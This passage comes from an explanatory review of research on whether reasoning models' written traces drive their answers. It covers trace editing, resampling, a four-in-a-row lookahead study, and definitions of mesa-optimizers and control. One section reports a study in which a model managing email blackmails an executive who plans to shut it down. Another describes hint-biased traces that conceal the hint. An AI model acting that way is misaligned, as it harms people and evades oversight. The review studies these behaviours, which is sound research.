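| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 39.8%, 44.3%, 0.222 | 91.3%, 5.7%, 0.861 |
| o4-mini | 88.3%, 1.6%, 0.869 | 87.5%, 1.7%, 0.860 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the steps general-purpose models write mostly don't affect their answers, while models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning do use their steps. But the high scores look suspicious. The sufficiency test shows the model the review itself, and a review has only two possible verdicts, so guessing would recover the original verdict about half the time. o4-mini recovered it 1.6% of the time. A strong model is unlikely to have reversed its verdict on nearly every review. More probably, the program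 that extracts the answers often failed to find one and counted this as a change. The R1 result for math raises the same doubt, since a model of that strength should usually be able to solve a grade-school problem from scratch.

Misreading the model's answers can change the results a great deal. On a task about news topics, a faulty answer-reading program gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%, and the corrected program gave 3.5%. The protocol also lacks a run in which the model sees its whole trace again unedited, which would show how often its answer changes without any edit to the trace. The R1 models in the study are smaller networks trained on R1's outputs, so they are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

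These objections don't explain the low scores, because unreadable answers would raise necessity. But a low score could also mean that a trace supports its answer in several ways. Basu and Chakraborty reply that with *k* independent routes to the answer, necessity should be at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply an absurd 1,000 routes. This gets the inequality backward, since 0.1% implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero if either suffices, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

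In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for dispensable text by estimating from the activations, at each step, whether the model had already committed to the correct answer, and checking whether that answer had appeared in the text. Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% involved steps where the internal signal barely moved, which they interpret as writing that continues after the answer has settled. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed accuracy (−0.002).

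This is better evidence of idle text than timing alone. The timing measure is crude because it treats the text as having reached the correct answer as soon as that answer appears, even if the model mentions it only as one candidate. Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where writing a trace helped accuracy more. A model may therefore need a trace even if it can do without some of the sentences in it.

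### Why a real search can score near zero

Deletion has a deeper problem as a test for search, because removing steps from a genuine search can leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the 24 trace records a genuine search, and a researcher deletes the line 32 − 8 = 24. The answer shouldn't change, because that line belongs to a candidate the model rejected. Deleting the remark that the 7 is unused shouldn't change the answer either. That remark prompted the model to turn back, but the successful line is already in the text when the researcher deletes it, so the model can read the solution there.

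A more thorough search makes this worse. Let *r* be the number of steps about rejected candidates and *s* the number that lead to the solution. If deleting a rejected step never changes the answer, then

necessity ≤ s / (r + s)

If a trace has 12 rejected steps and three that lead to the solution, its necessity can't exceed 20%. Basu and Chakraborty say that steps matter only above 20%, so a model that always wrote such traces would fail their test however carefully it searched. A long calculation with no alternatives could score close to 100%, because each line depends on the one before. As a measure of search, the score therefore comes close to ranking traces in the wrong order.

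### Letting the model write a new continuation

Resampling partly avoids this problem, because it returns the model to the moment before a step and shows where it goes without it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They chose ten math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. A sentence's importance is

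importance(S) = D_KL(answers with a different sentence in place of S ‖ answers with S)

where D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The "different sentence" must differ in meaning, or the comparison would show nothing.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, were more important than calculations. Forcing the model to answer immediately gave the opposite ranking, because a calculation changes that immediate answer. But once the model has written a plan, it will usually carry out the calculation anyway.

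One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three. In its 13th sentence the model suggested converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of eventually reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect this sentence's effect, since the suggestion doesn't yet contain the answer. The model later wrote that 19 and 20 conflicted, rechecked its arithmetic, and explained the mistake about leading zeros. Bogdan and colleagues found that blocking the network's access to the earlier sentence about rechecking 20 affected the later sentences about the conflict, so the two candidate answers, the check and the choice were linked by more than their order in the text.

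*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple, 2026) uses the same idea to measure progress. It defines the potential of an unfinished trace as the chance that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from there, estimated from 128 continuations. In traces that reached correct answers on hard competition problems, the potential often rose steeply at a few points. Some of these were recognizable insights, such as noticing that a problem is symmetric, but others were puzzling because the step looked trivial. The potential also fell, often when the model followed a promising-looking line that led nowhere. Such tangents appeared in 18% of the correct traces of Qwen3-32B and 41% of those of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In other traces, the potential stayed near zero until the very end, usually because the model had guessed.

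A search that reaches a dead end should show a fall followed by a recovery. The recovery shows that leaving the tangent helped, but not that the model left because it had judged the tangent hopeless. A flat stretch doesn't prove that the text in it is unnecessary. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that a model always gets right but still has to carry out.

A model can also regenerate an idea after a researcher removes it from the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea stayed out, and counted the rounds this took. In one scenario, a model manages a company's email, where messages show that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In traces that led to blackmail, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the decision.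 Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect on it. The stated motive was therefore probably not the reason for the choice, though Macar and colleagues note that a drive for self-preservation could still exist in the activations.

The same study also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt. In this scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten insertions but only 11.4% of sentences that it had generated itself at that point. On math problems the pattern reversed, and it ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of its own. When an edit has no effect, the reason may therefore lie more in how the edit was made than in the role of the trace.

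### Changing an evaluation instead of deleting it

A sharper test is to change the information about a candidate in the trace and check whether the model's choice changes accordingly. Suppose a model has to pick the faster of two routes. In its trace, it calculates 40 minutes for the coast road and 55 for the highway, then picks the coast road. The researcher edits the trace just before the point where the model makes its choice.

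| Edit | Choice if the comparison decides | Choice if the trace is narration |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the highway's time | Coast road | Coast road |
| Change the coast road from 40 to 45 | Coast road | Coast road |
| Change the coast road from 40 to 70 | Highway | Coast road |
| Change the highway from 55 to 30 | Highway | Coast road |

Only the last two edits can distinguish search from narration, because only they reverse the order of the times. The change from 40 to 45 is a good control because a model that switched routes after it would be reacting to the edit itself rather than to the comparison of times.

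If the model corrects the planted time and keeps the coast road, its choice still agrees with its final times. The evidence against search is a choice that contradicts an evaluation the model did not correct. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts misleading reasoning, partly tests for this by requiring the reasoning and the answer to agree both before and after the insertion. But it also requires one of them to change, so a model that reasons its way back to its original view fails.

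In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models, using tasks in which the model's written judgments determine the correct decision. For example, a model grading a chemistry answer marks six to eight items as true or false, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the true ones. Flipping an item therefore gives exactly one correct new grade. The researchers measured how often a model's decision matched its own judgments and how often it matched both before and after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower.

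The models followed edits to the written steps much less often when they had another way to reach the answer. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, matched its own rubric 83% of the time, and 70% when it also had to follow the edit. When it predicted the output of a short program from a written record of the program's steps, the figures were 74% and 16%. It could work out the output from the program itself, and it had to ignore a false value in the record to get the output right. Arithmetic also caused some failures, since the gap largely disappeared when a tool calculated the decision. Somov and colleagues conclude that such judgments influence decisions without reliably determining them. Their models were grading rather than searching, and weren't writing free reasoning traces, but the test does examine one part of a search, the final move from evaluations to a decision.

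### When the edit changes the process

All of these edits rely on the model treating the altered text as it would have treated its own. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) found that it may not. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, the steps were 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. They changed the second 511 to 611, which should make the next sum 641. The model wrote the sum that followed from such an edit only 21.1% of the time, and the average across five kinds of step was 39.3%.

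The written steps can affect the model's output, although the results so far suggest that they mostly don't. When the researchers changed both copies of 511, the model followed the edit every time. The final answer showed a similar pattern. The trace states the total twice, and changing only the last copy never altered the answer, while changing both altered it 99.2% of the time.

Kang, Musker and colleagues then tested the role of attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier text. They recorded attention patterns from unedited runs on other sums and forced the model to use them while it read the edited trace. The model now followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from edited runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so forcing recorded patterns on the model didn't by itself cause the change. The model apparently relies on the written sum normally but uses other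 sources when that sum looks wrong, so planting an error changes the dependence it was meant to measure.

They also let the model continue freely after an error and labeled 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 10.0% it invented an extra step that led back to the right total, and in the remaining 13.3% it stated the right total, contradicting its own working. A researcher who recorded only final answers would treat both the open corrections and the contradictions as signs that the text didn't matter.

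The model may not need a trace for sums this easy, so the effect could be smaller on harder problems. Still, an unchanged answer after a corruption or deletion is weaker evidence of narration than it seems, particularly if the trace repeats itself. This caveat applies to the low necessity found for general-purpose models and to the replaced text in the study by Li and colleagues. It applies less to resampling, because the model reads only text it might have written anyway.

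The error can also go the other way. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models chains of invented facts to follow, then changed one written step to name a different item. With Qwen3-4B, editing the text switched the answer to the predicted one 88.2% of the time, while replacing only the activations at that step did so 76.9% of the time. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model uses its steps. The gap may be partly due to the method, because they replaced activations at only one layer. Even altering the underlying fact in this way switched the answer only 83% of the time. This model followed edits much more often than the one doing sums, probably because a wrong sum is easier to spot than a wrong invented name.

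### When text changes the answer without search

A trace can affect an answer by persuasion. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong option. They picked 40 traces that ended on that option without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, each followed by longer and longer pieces of its trace. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the wrong option. The word "wait" was also 30% rarer in traces influenced by a hint. Macar and colleagues describe this as genuine but biased reasoning, but the experiment alone can't distinguish that from a one-sided argument that a reader simply accepts.

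Sometimes a stated conclusion is enough to change a model's answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) found that performance depended mainly on whether the prompt included the final answer, and much less on the reasoning steps. When Basu and Chakraborty showed an R1 model its own reasoning with a wrong answer attached, the model agreed with that answer 21.6% of the time.

Text can also help by giving the network more forward passes, as in the experiments where strings of dots replaced a readable trace. Truncation and deletion both shorten the text, so a worse answer afterward may reflect lost computation rather than lost content. Replacing the text with filler of the same length separates the two. So does changing one number without changing the length, since extra computation can't explain why the answer changes to exactly what the new number implies. Extra passes are also unlikely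 to explain another of Apple's results, in which weaker models solved problems that had been beyond them after reading as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's trace. The weaker models could already generate text of any length, so the content of the stronger model's trace probably helped them.

Even when an answer depends on the content of each step, the model may not be searching. In the task with invented facts, changing a name usually changes the answer in the predicted way, but there is only one fact to follow at each point, so the model never has to choose between candidates.

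## Whether models act on the lookahead they write

A model playing a board game can use its reasoning trace to work out the consequences of each candidate move before choosing one. It might write that it could take the center, that its opponent would then block, and that a move at the edge would therefore be better. If this is a search, the judgment about the later position has to count for or against the first move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They mapped the search tree in the text, compared ways of evaluating it to find which best explained the moves, and then removed parts of the text to see whether the moves changed.

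### The game and the trees

Chen and colleagues used a version of four-in-a-row in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a grid with four rows and nine columns. The first to line up four pieces horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. They chose this game because models have probably seen far less of it than of chess or Go, and are therefore less likely to play from memory. Psychologists had also already modeled how people play it.

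The tournament had 27 entrants, and each pair played four games. Many of the models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 entrants with full traces available. These included DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen and Kimi models, and GPT-OSS-120B, which entered twice, at medium and high reasoning effort. Together they produced 9,696 traces in 1,092 games.

GPT-5 read each response and listed every move that the model had explicitly considered, with instructions not to add moves that weren't in the text. The first level of the resulting tree holds the model's candidate moves, the second holds the opponent's replies, the third holds the model's answers, and so on. Each level is one *ply*, a single move by one player. If a model writes, "If I play (2,4), they can reply at (1,3) or (2,2). Or I could play (0,3)," the tree has two candidates, one with two replies and one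 with none.

A person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand to check the extraction. The hand-drawn and extracted trees had an average similarity of 0.956 on the edit-distance scale that Zeng and colleagues had used for other tasks. Three-quarters of the pairs were identical, and 98.6% had the same maximum depth. GPT-5 made slightly more mistakes on deeper moves, but it added about as many moves as it missed, so the extraction did not make the traces seem shallower than they were.

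### Depth and breadth

The trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across the 14 entrants, with a mean of 1.78. The hand-drawn trees contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies to them, so at least three-quarters of the first moves had no reply.

Entrants with larger trees won more often. When Chen and colleagues predicted winning rates from depth and breadth together, breadth (the number of first moves considered) was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence that depth is useless, because there were only 14 data points and entrants that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

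GPT-OSS-120B allows a cleaner comparison because the same network played at both effort settings. At high effort, it wrote larger trees and won more games. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that search effort improves play. But high effort also gives the network more forward passes, which could improve play regardless of the text's content.

They contrast the models' 1.78 plies with a figure of 4 to 6 for people, from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). The two numbers measure different things. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that planning can't be observed directly, so psychologists mostly infer it by fitting a model to people's choices. Van Opheusden and colleagues wrote a program that searches for good moves in four-in-a-row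 and adjusted its settings until it predicted each person's moves as well as possible. Planning depth is the length of the line of play that the program rates best for both sides when its search ends.

The estimate has some independent support, because the squares the program searched resembled the squares players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.535. But van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that players report looking less far ahead than the estimate, and that the program plans later moves only loosely. The program also often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, and the estimated depth fell when the researchers added a rule to stop it earlier. A fair comparison would use the same method for people and models, either by fitting the program to the models' moves or by extracting trees from people thinking aloud. The gap might well remain, but these figures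 don't establish its size.

Chen and colleagues also describe human performance as driven primarily by deep search, which is a stronger claim than the human study makes. In one of that study's experiments, 30 people practiced over five sessions and gained 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. In the fitted program, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. In another experiment, people planned further ahead when they had more time per move, but did not play better. Beginners may not search deeply anyway. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a style of thinking that sounds much like the models' traces.

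### From a tree to a move

A trace can contain deep lines of play that don't influence the model's move. To test whether the lines influenced the move, Chen and colleagues needed to predict what a model would play if it used the whole search tree and what it would play if it used only part of it.

The classical method for using a whole tree is minimax. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) introduces it as a formal version of what most chess players supposedly do, which is to look a few moves ahead, judge the resulting positions, and play the move they like best. Minimax also assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches. Then, in a step called *value backup*, it passes the scores back up the tree, taking the highest score where the player is to move and the lowest where the opponent is.

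The scores come from an evaluation function, which Chen and colleagues adapted from the human study:

h(s) = w_0 (c_own − c_opp) + Σ w_i (C × n_i,own − n_i,opp)

Here s is a position, and c measures how close a player's pieces are to the center. The n_i are the counts of four patterns: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. Incomplete patterns count only if they can still become four in a row. The weights w set how much each feature counts, and C sets how much a player's own patterns count relative to the opponent's.

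Four rules then turn these scores into a value V for each first move:

- **No-tree:** V(s) = h(s) for the position after every legal move, whether or not the trace mentions it.
- **Myopic:** V(s) = h(s) for the position after each first move in the tree. Everything deeper is ignored.
- **Full-tree:** V(s) = h(s) where a written line ends. Elsewhere, V(s) = max V(s′) if the model is to move and min V(s′) if the opponent is, where s′ stands for the positions that follow s in the tree.
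- **Discount:** V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (the max or min from the full-tree rule), with γ between 0 and 1. Where a line ends, V(s) = h(s).

Suppose a trace considers two moves. Move A leads to a position that scores 3, but the worst reply lowers it to −5. Move B leads to a position that scores 1, and the worst reply lowers it to 0. The discount rule gives A a value of 3(1 − γ) − 5γ = 3 − 8γ and B a value of 1 − γ. These are equal when γ = 2/7, or about 0.29.

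| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3 | 1 | A |
| Discount, γ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | A |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | B |
| Full-tree (minimax) | −5 | 0 | B |

Real players are not perfectly consistent, so each rule gives probabilities instead of a single choice:

P(move i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

With the values above, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, while the full-tree rule gives it less than 1%. If the model plays A, that turn is strong evidence for the myopic rule. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each rule and each language model, so that each rule predicted the moves as well as it could.

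### Which rule predicted the moves

The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough usable data. On turns where only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The full-tree rule did worse as the trees got deeper. When γ was fitted freely in the discount rule, it came out close to zero for every entrant, so deeper positions received almost no weight. In the human study, by contrast, a model that searched a tree predicted people's moves better than one that did not.

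Chen and colleagues checked whether the fitting method could have produced this result by itself. They simulated players that followed each rule on the same trees, then tested whether the method identified the correct rule from the moves. It succeeded for 12 of the 13 entrants and failed only for the one with the least data.

They also tried a more general evaluation function, in case the original patterns favored the myopic rule. It counted every combination of own and opposing pieces in each line of four squares. The myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for every entrant, and γ was zero for ten of them. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44. The highest value was for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. It is enough to switch the choice to B in the example with moves A and B, so deeper positions may have had some influence on the model's moves. At high effort, the model wrote larger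 trees, but its γ was only 0.21.

Two features of the method could still make lookahead seem less influential than it was. First, the myopic rule already contains some lookahead, because three in a row with an empty fourth square is valuable only for what can happen on the next move. If a model writes that its opponent will win at (1,4) unless it blocks, the tree records this as a reply, but the evaluation function has already counted the same threat on the board. A model could therefore choose its move because of the reply it wrote and still look myopic. The more general evaluation function has the same problem, because it also counts lines with three pieces and a gap.

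The other is that the full-tree rule treats candidates unequally when the model examines only some of them in the trace. Suppose a model's favorite move scores 3, and the model finds that the worst reply leaves it with 0.5. A rival move scores 1, and the trace includes no reply to it. The full-tree rule compares 0.5 with 1 and predicts the rival, although the rival would probably have lost value too if the model had examined it. A model that looked at the reply to its favorite, judged it harmless and played the favorite would count as evidence for the myopic rule. Since most candidates had no written reply, this could have happened often. The program in the human study is less exposed to this problem because it builds its own tree, so when its favorite drops below a rival, it can examine the rival next.

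The no-tree rule did worst, which Chen and colleagues take as confirmation that the trees carry information about the choice. But part of its disadvantage comes from the way the data were prepared. The extraction counted the move the model finally announced as a candidate, and the researchers dropped any turn where the move played was missing from the tree. The other rules therefore chose from a short list that always included the move played, while the no-tree rule chose from every empty square.

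### Cutting a branch out of the trace

These comparisons are correlations, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph by its role, the first move it belonged to, and the depth of any future moves it mentioned. The researchers removed the paragraphs that announced the decision, along with the material they were testing, and gave the edited trace back to the model. The model then had to answer within 64 new tokens, so it could not redo the analysis.

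Removing everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of cases, depending on the model. When Chen and colleagues put back only the shallow paragraphs, those in which every future move mentioned was a candidate first move, the rates fell to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. For Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, whose rate fell from 32.0% to 4.1%, restoring deeper paragraphs too lowered the rate only slightly further, to 3.7%. Removing only the announcement of the decision changed 2.1% of that model's moves.

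Removing the longest branch about a move the model had rejected changed only 1.2% of Qwen's decisions, but it would also change few decisions in a genuine search.

The written analysis of the chosen move clearly had some effect, but Qwen played the same move 68% of the time without it. The edited trace still contained its opening survey of the board, which may have pointed to an obvious block or win, and the model could still read the position in the question. On many turns, then, the branch may have explained a move that the model would have made anyway. The model with the 60.2% rate depended on its branches much more.

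The result for shallow paragraphs is harder to interpret, because a shallow paragraph can contain the conclusion of a deep analysis. A trace might work through replies and counter-replies for three paragraphs, then end with "So (1,4) looks strong." That last paragraph names only a first move, so it goes back in with the shallow ones, and the model can read the conclusion without the analysis behind it. Deleting the analysis at this stage can't show that it had no effect, since it may have determined the conclusion.

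The definition of a deeper paragraph causes a similar problem. In the second round of restoration, the researchers put back paragraphs whose future moves were all replies by the opponent. A sentence such as "If I play (1,4), they will block at (1,5)" mentions both a first move and a reply, so a paragraph containing it fits neither group and was not restored. This is probably the most common way to write lookahead. The small improvement from 4.1% to 3.7% is therefore weak evidence of what such paragraphs contribute.

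Researchers could use the labels to run a better experiment, because Claude also marked the paragraphs that closed a branch with a verdict. They could withhold those verdict paragraphs and restore only the shallow paragraphs written before any lookahead. They could also rewrite a deep line so that the opponent wins, delete the old verdict, and see whether the model abandons the move.

### One step of search

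Chen and colleagues conclude that models write out what looks like a tree search but decide by a myopic mechanism. On a natural reading, the models search only one step ahead, and the deeper steps they write don't affect their decisions.

Looking one move ahead still counts as search under the working definition, as long as the model judges the position each move would produce and picks the move that leads to the best one. Part of human skill may work in much the same way. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the human study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead.

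But the study does not establish that the model performs even this one step in the text. The extracted trees contain moves but no evaluations of them, and the researchers computed the scores by applying their own formula to the board. A model that compared the squares in its activations and then wrote about several of them would fit the myopic rule just as well. The editing experiment is better evidence that the text affects the model's decisions, since removing a branch changed between a third and three-fifths of them.

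Two kinds of evidence support the claim that the deeper lookahead is narration, and they have different weaknesses. Hidden verdicts could explain why shallow paragraphs were enough to restore the decision, but not why the myopic rule predicted the moves better. The problems with the evaluation function and the uneven trees could explain the predictions, but not the editing results. Together, the results make it likely that lookahead seldom overturned the move favored by a one-step judgment, at least in this game and for these models. It may still have done so sometimes. On 512 turns, the full-tree rule predicted the move and the myopic rule did not. Some of those correct predictions were surely luck, but on other turns the model may have switched moves after finding a strong reply.

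### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true. Models may be unable to carry values back up a tree that is scattered over a long text. They may have learned a shortcut instead, such as responding to the most obvious threat. Or their predictions of later positions may be so unreliable that ignoring them is sensible.

The first explanation is about what networks can do. *Internal Tree Search Execution in Transformers* shows how to construct a transformer, the type of network behind these models, that controls simple tree searches by itself, so the architecture does not rule out branching, scoring and backtracking. However, a network built by hand for a tidy notation is very different from one that learned from ordinary text. The gains that Kang and colleagues got from marking branches also suggest that keeping track of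 branches in text is hard.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives examples of unreliable predictions in tic-tac-toe. In one, a model wrote a plan that would force its opponent to reply in the center square, which was already occupied. Its move was still optimal, but only two squares were free, so a guess would have had a good chance of being right. On another board, with six empty squares, the model wrote that there was only one, and its move was again optimal. A player that applied minimax to these descriptions could easily have gone wrong. The examples suggest that the model was choosing its moves from the original question and not from the positions it described.

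Four-in-a-row makes the same kind of error likely, because the models received the board as a line of letters and numbers and had to track each imagined position in text. People in the human study could look at a picture of the board. A model might make better use of lookahead in a task where it can describe later states accurately, such as the game of 24, where a state is the numbers left. Chen and colleagues list testing only one game as a limitation.

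If the later positions are too unreliable to use, giving the model a correct board after every imagined move should make its choices follow the deeper lines more closely. If the model instead has trouble carrying values back through a long text, a short note at the end of each branch stating its worst outcome would help more than correct boards. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models during training for using deep lookahead, but a model that misdescribes the board would first have to learn to describe it correctly.

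## What makes a searching system an optimizer

A model that picks a move in four-in-a-row by comparing the positions one step ahead is searching under the working definition. Alignment researchers also want to know whether such a system is an *optimizer*, with an objective of its own that may differ from the one its developers intended. They disagree about what kind of search an optimizer must perform, and some think it doesn't need to search at all.

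### The 2019 definition

Most of the discussion starts from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function (a rule that gives each possibility a score), and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system".

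A program that plans car journeys meets every part of this definition. The search is internal because the program itself compares routes. A road sign pointing to the quickest route does no comparing, though the engineer who put it up may have compared routes. The search space is the set of possible routes; for other systems it could be a set of outputs, policies or strategies. The program scores each route by travel time, and shorter times score better. Some part of the program calculates travel time, so the objective is represented inside it.

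That last condition goes beyond the working definition of search. Someone looking for an apartment might reject one for the noise, another for the rent and a third for the landlord, without a single scale on which to score all three. This is a search, but it may have no explicitly represented objective function.

It can also be hard to say what a system represents. In a 2021 interview with Hubinger on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan described a badly written maze program. Its utility variable holds a function that favors long paths, but its maximizer variable mistakenly holds a function that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one named in the code. This seems right, and it means that identifying an objective requires working out which criterion determines the output, rather than relying on a label.

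Training is an optimizer because it searches through a network's possible settings for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer*. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer* and the criterion it searches by its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a second agent inside it.

### Why structure and not behavior

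Hubinger and colleagues do not count a bottle cap as an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably, because it runs no algorithm and the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, they say that training optimizes image-classification networks for low error, but the networks generally do not optimize anything themselves.

A definition based on behavior alone could not exclude the bottle cap as an optimizer, because any behavior maximizes some objective. The cap's objective could be 1 if it does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. Such an objective is useless for predicting anything.

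Hubinger explained on AXRP that the definition is meant to help answer how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Filan objected that training selects networks by their behavior, so behavior should be easier to predict than internal structure. Hubinger replied that very different networks can behave identically during training. Which network results then depends on training's other tendencies, such as a bias toward simple solutions, and nobody can judge whether a search procedure is simple without knowing its internal structure.

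Hubinger describes a model trained on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the model might get lost, go to the exit, or go skillfully to the arrow. Its behavior in training is consistent with all three outcomes. The example is a good argument for looking inside models, but a weaker one for making search the test for an optimizer, because a model could head for anything green without searching and still end up at the wrong place.

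The definition is also hard to apply. When asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said "I have no idea" and guessed that most networks of the time were not. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, looked as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger suspected it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" that training had selected because they led to wins.

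Even people are hard to classify. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution as the base optimizer and the human brain as the mesa-optimizer. Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, objects that most human optimization is implicit, so by this definition people are not mesa-optimizers. Hubinger answered on AXRP that people mostly act on heuristics but sometimes revise them by careful search and planning, which makes them genuine but atypical examples. Filan asked whether somebody who plans to play go, and then plans moves during the game, is a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because the same machinery does both kinds of planning.

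Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. *Searching for Search* grants that the definition has clear examples, but adds that "we don't even know what 'search' is" once we look beyond them.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that the definition covers only one of two things people mean by optimization.

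*Selection* compares explicit options. Demski's example is simulated annealing, which could be used to find good settings for a network's many variables. The algorithm constructs one combination of settings, gets a score for it, and tries again, with better results over time, until it outputs a single choice. Trying a poor combination wastes only computing time and doesn't make any other combination worse.

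*Control* means steering along the one path actually taken. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it can't fly the route several times and keep the best attempt, and an early mistake changes which options remain. Its success is also harder to measure than that of simulated annealing, whose output we can compare with randomly chosen combinations. To say that the missile hit a small target among many possibilities, we have to imagine flights that never took place.

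A missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from formulas. Demski isn't sure that real missiles work this way, but one that did would have a represented objective and would reason about how to achieve it. It still wouldn't meet the 2019 definition, because it never compares alternatives.

A chess program combines control and selection. It is a controller because every move it makes in the game is final. It chooses each move by selection, examining many possibilities and discarding nearly all of them. Demski calls this use of selection the best known way to build a powerful controller.

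Controllers also occur inside searches. An efficient search doesn't try options at random, so a controller has to choose which option to evaluate next. This is a control problem even if the search can return to any option, because the computing time spent on each evaluation can't be recovered. This controller may itself contain a search. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, for example, build a model of where good options are likely to be, and a program could search that model before choosing what to test.

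Demski's main objection is that the 2019 definition leaves out powerful controllers. He orders his examples from a bottle cap, which has no sensors, through a thermostat, a plant and a missile to a chess program. The plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, with no apparent stored target. He thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program. A trained network could be like the plant, steering strongly toward the wrong outcome without comparing any plans. Demski thinks such a network is less likely to plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop, but it could still be severely misaligned. He also says nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

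Demski also tried, without success, to make the boundary between selection and control precise. Selection usually has better feedback than control, but gradient descent, which is selection, often works with noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. In control, earlier choices usually affect later ones. But a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds has the same options on every turn, and Demski still counts this as control because every pull wins or loses real money. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, from the inside and from the outside, rather than two kinds of system.

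### Systems that return to their target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. This definition of optimization does not mention search.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)². At each step it subtracts 0.001 times the slope:

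x_new = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

When the program starts from 1, its first step moves x to 1.004, and later steps approach 1.414. If somebody changes x to 1.3 or 5 while the program is running, x still approaches 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Not every first guess works, although Flint says any number will. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, and from 30 it overshoots by more at every step. These failures fit Flint's general point that every basin has an edge.

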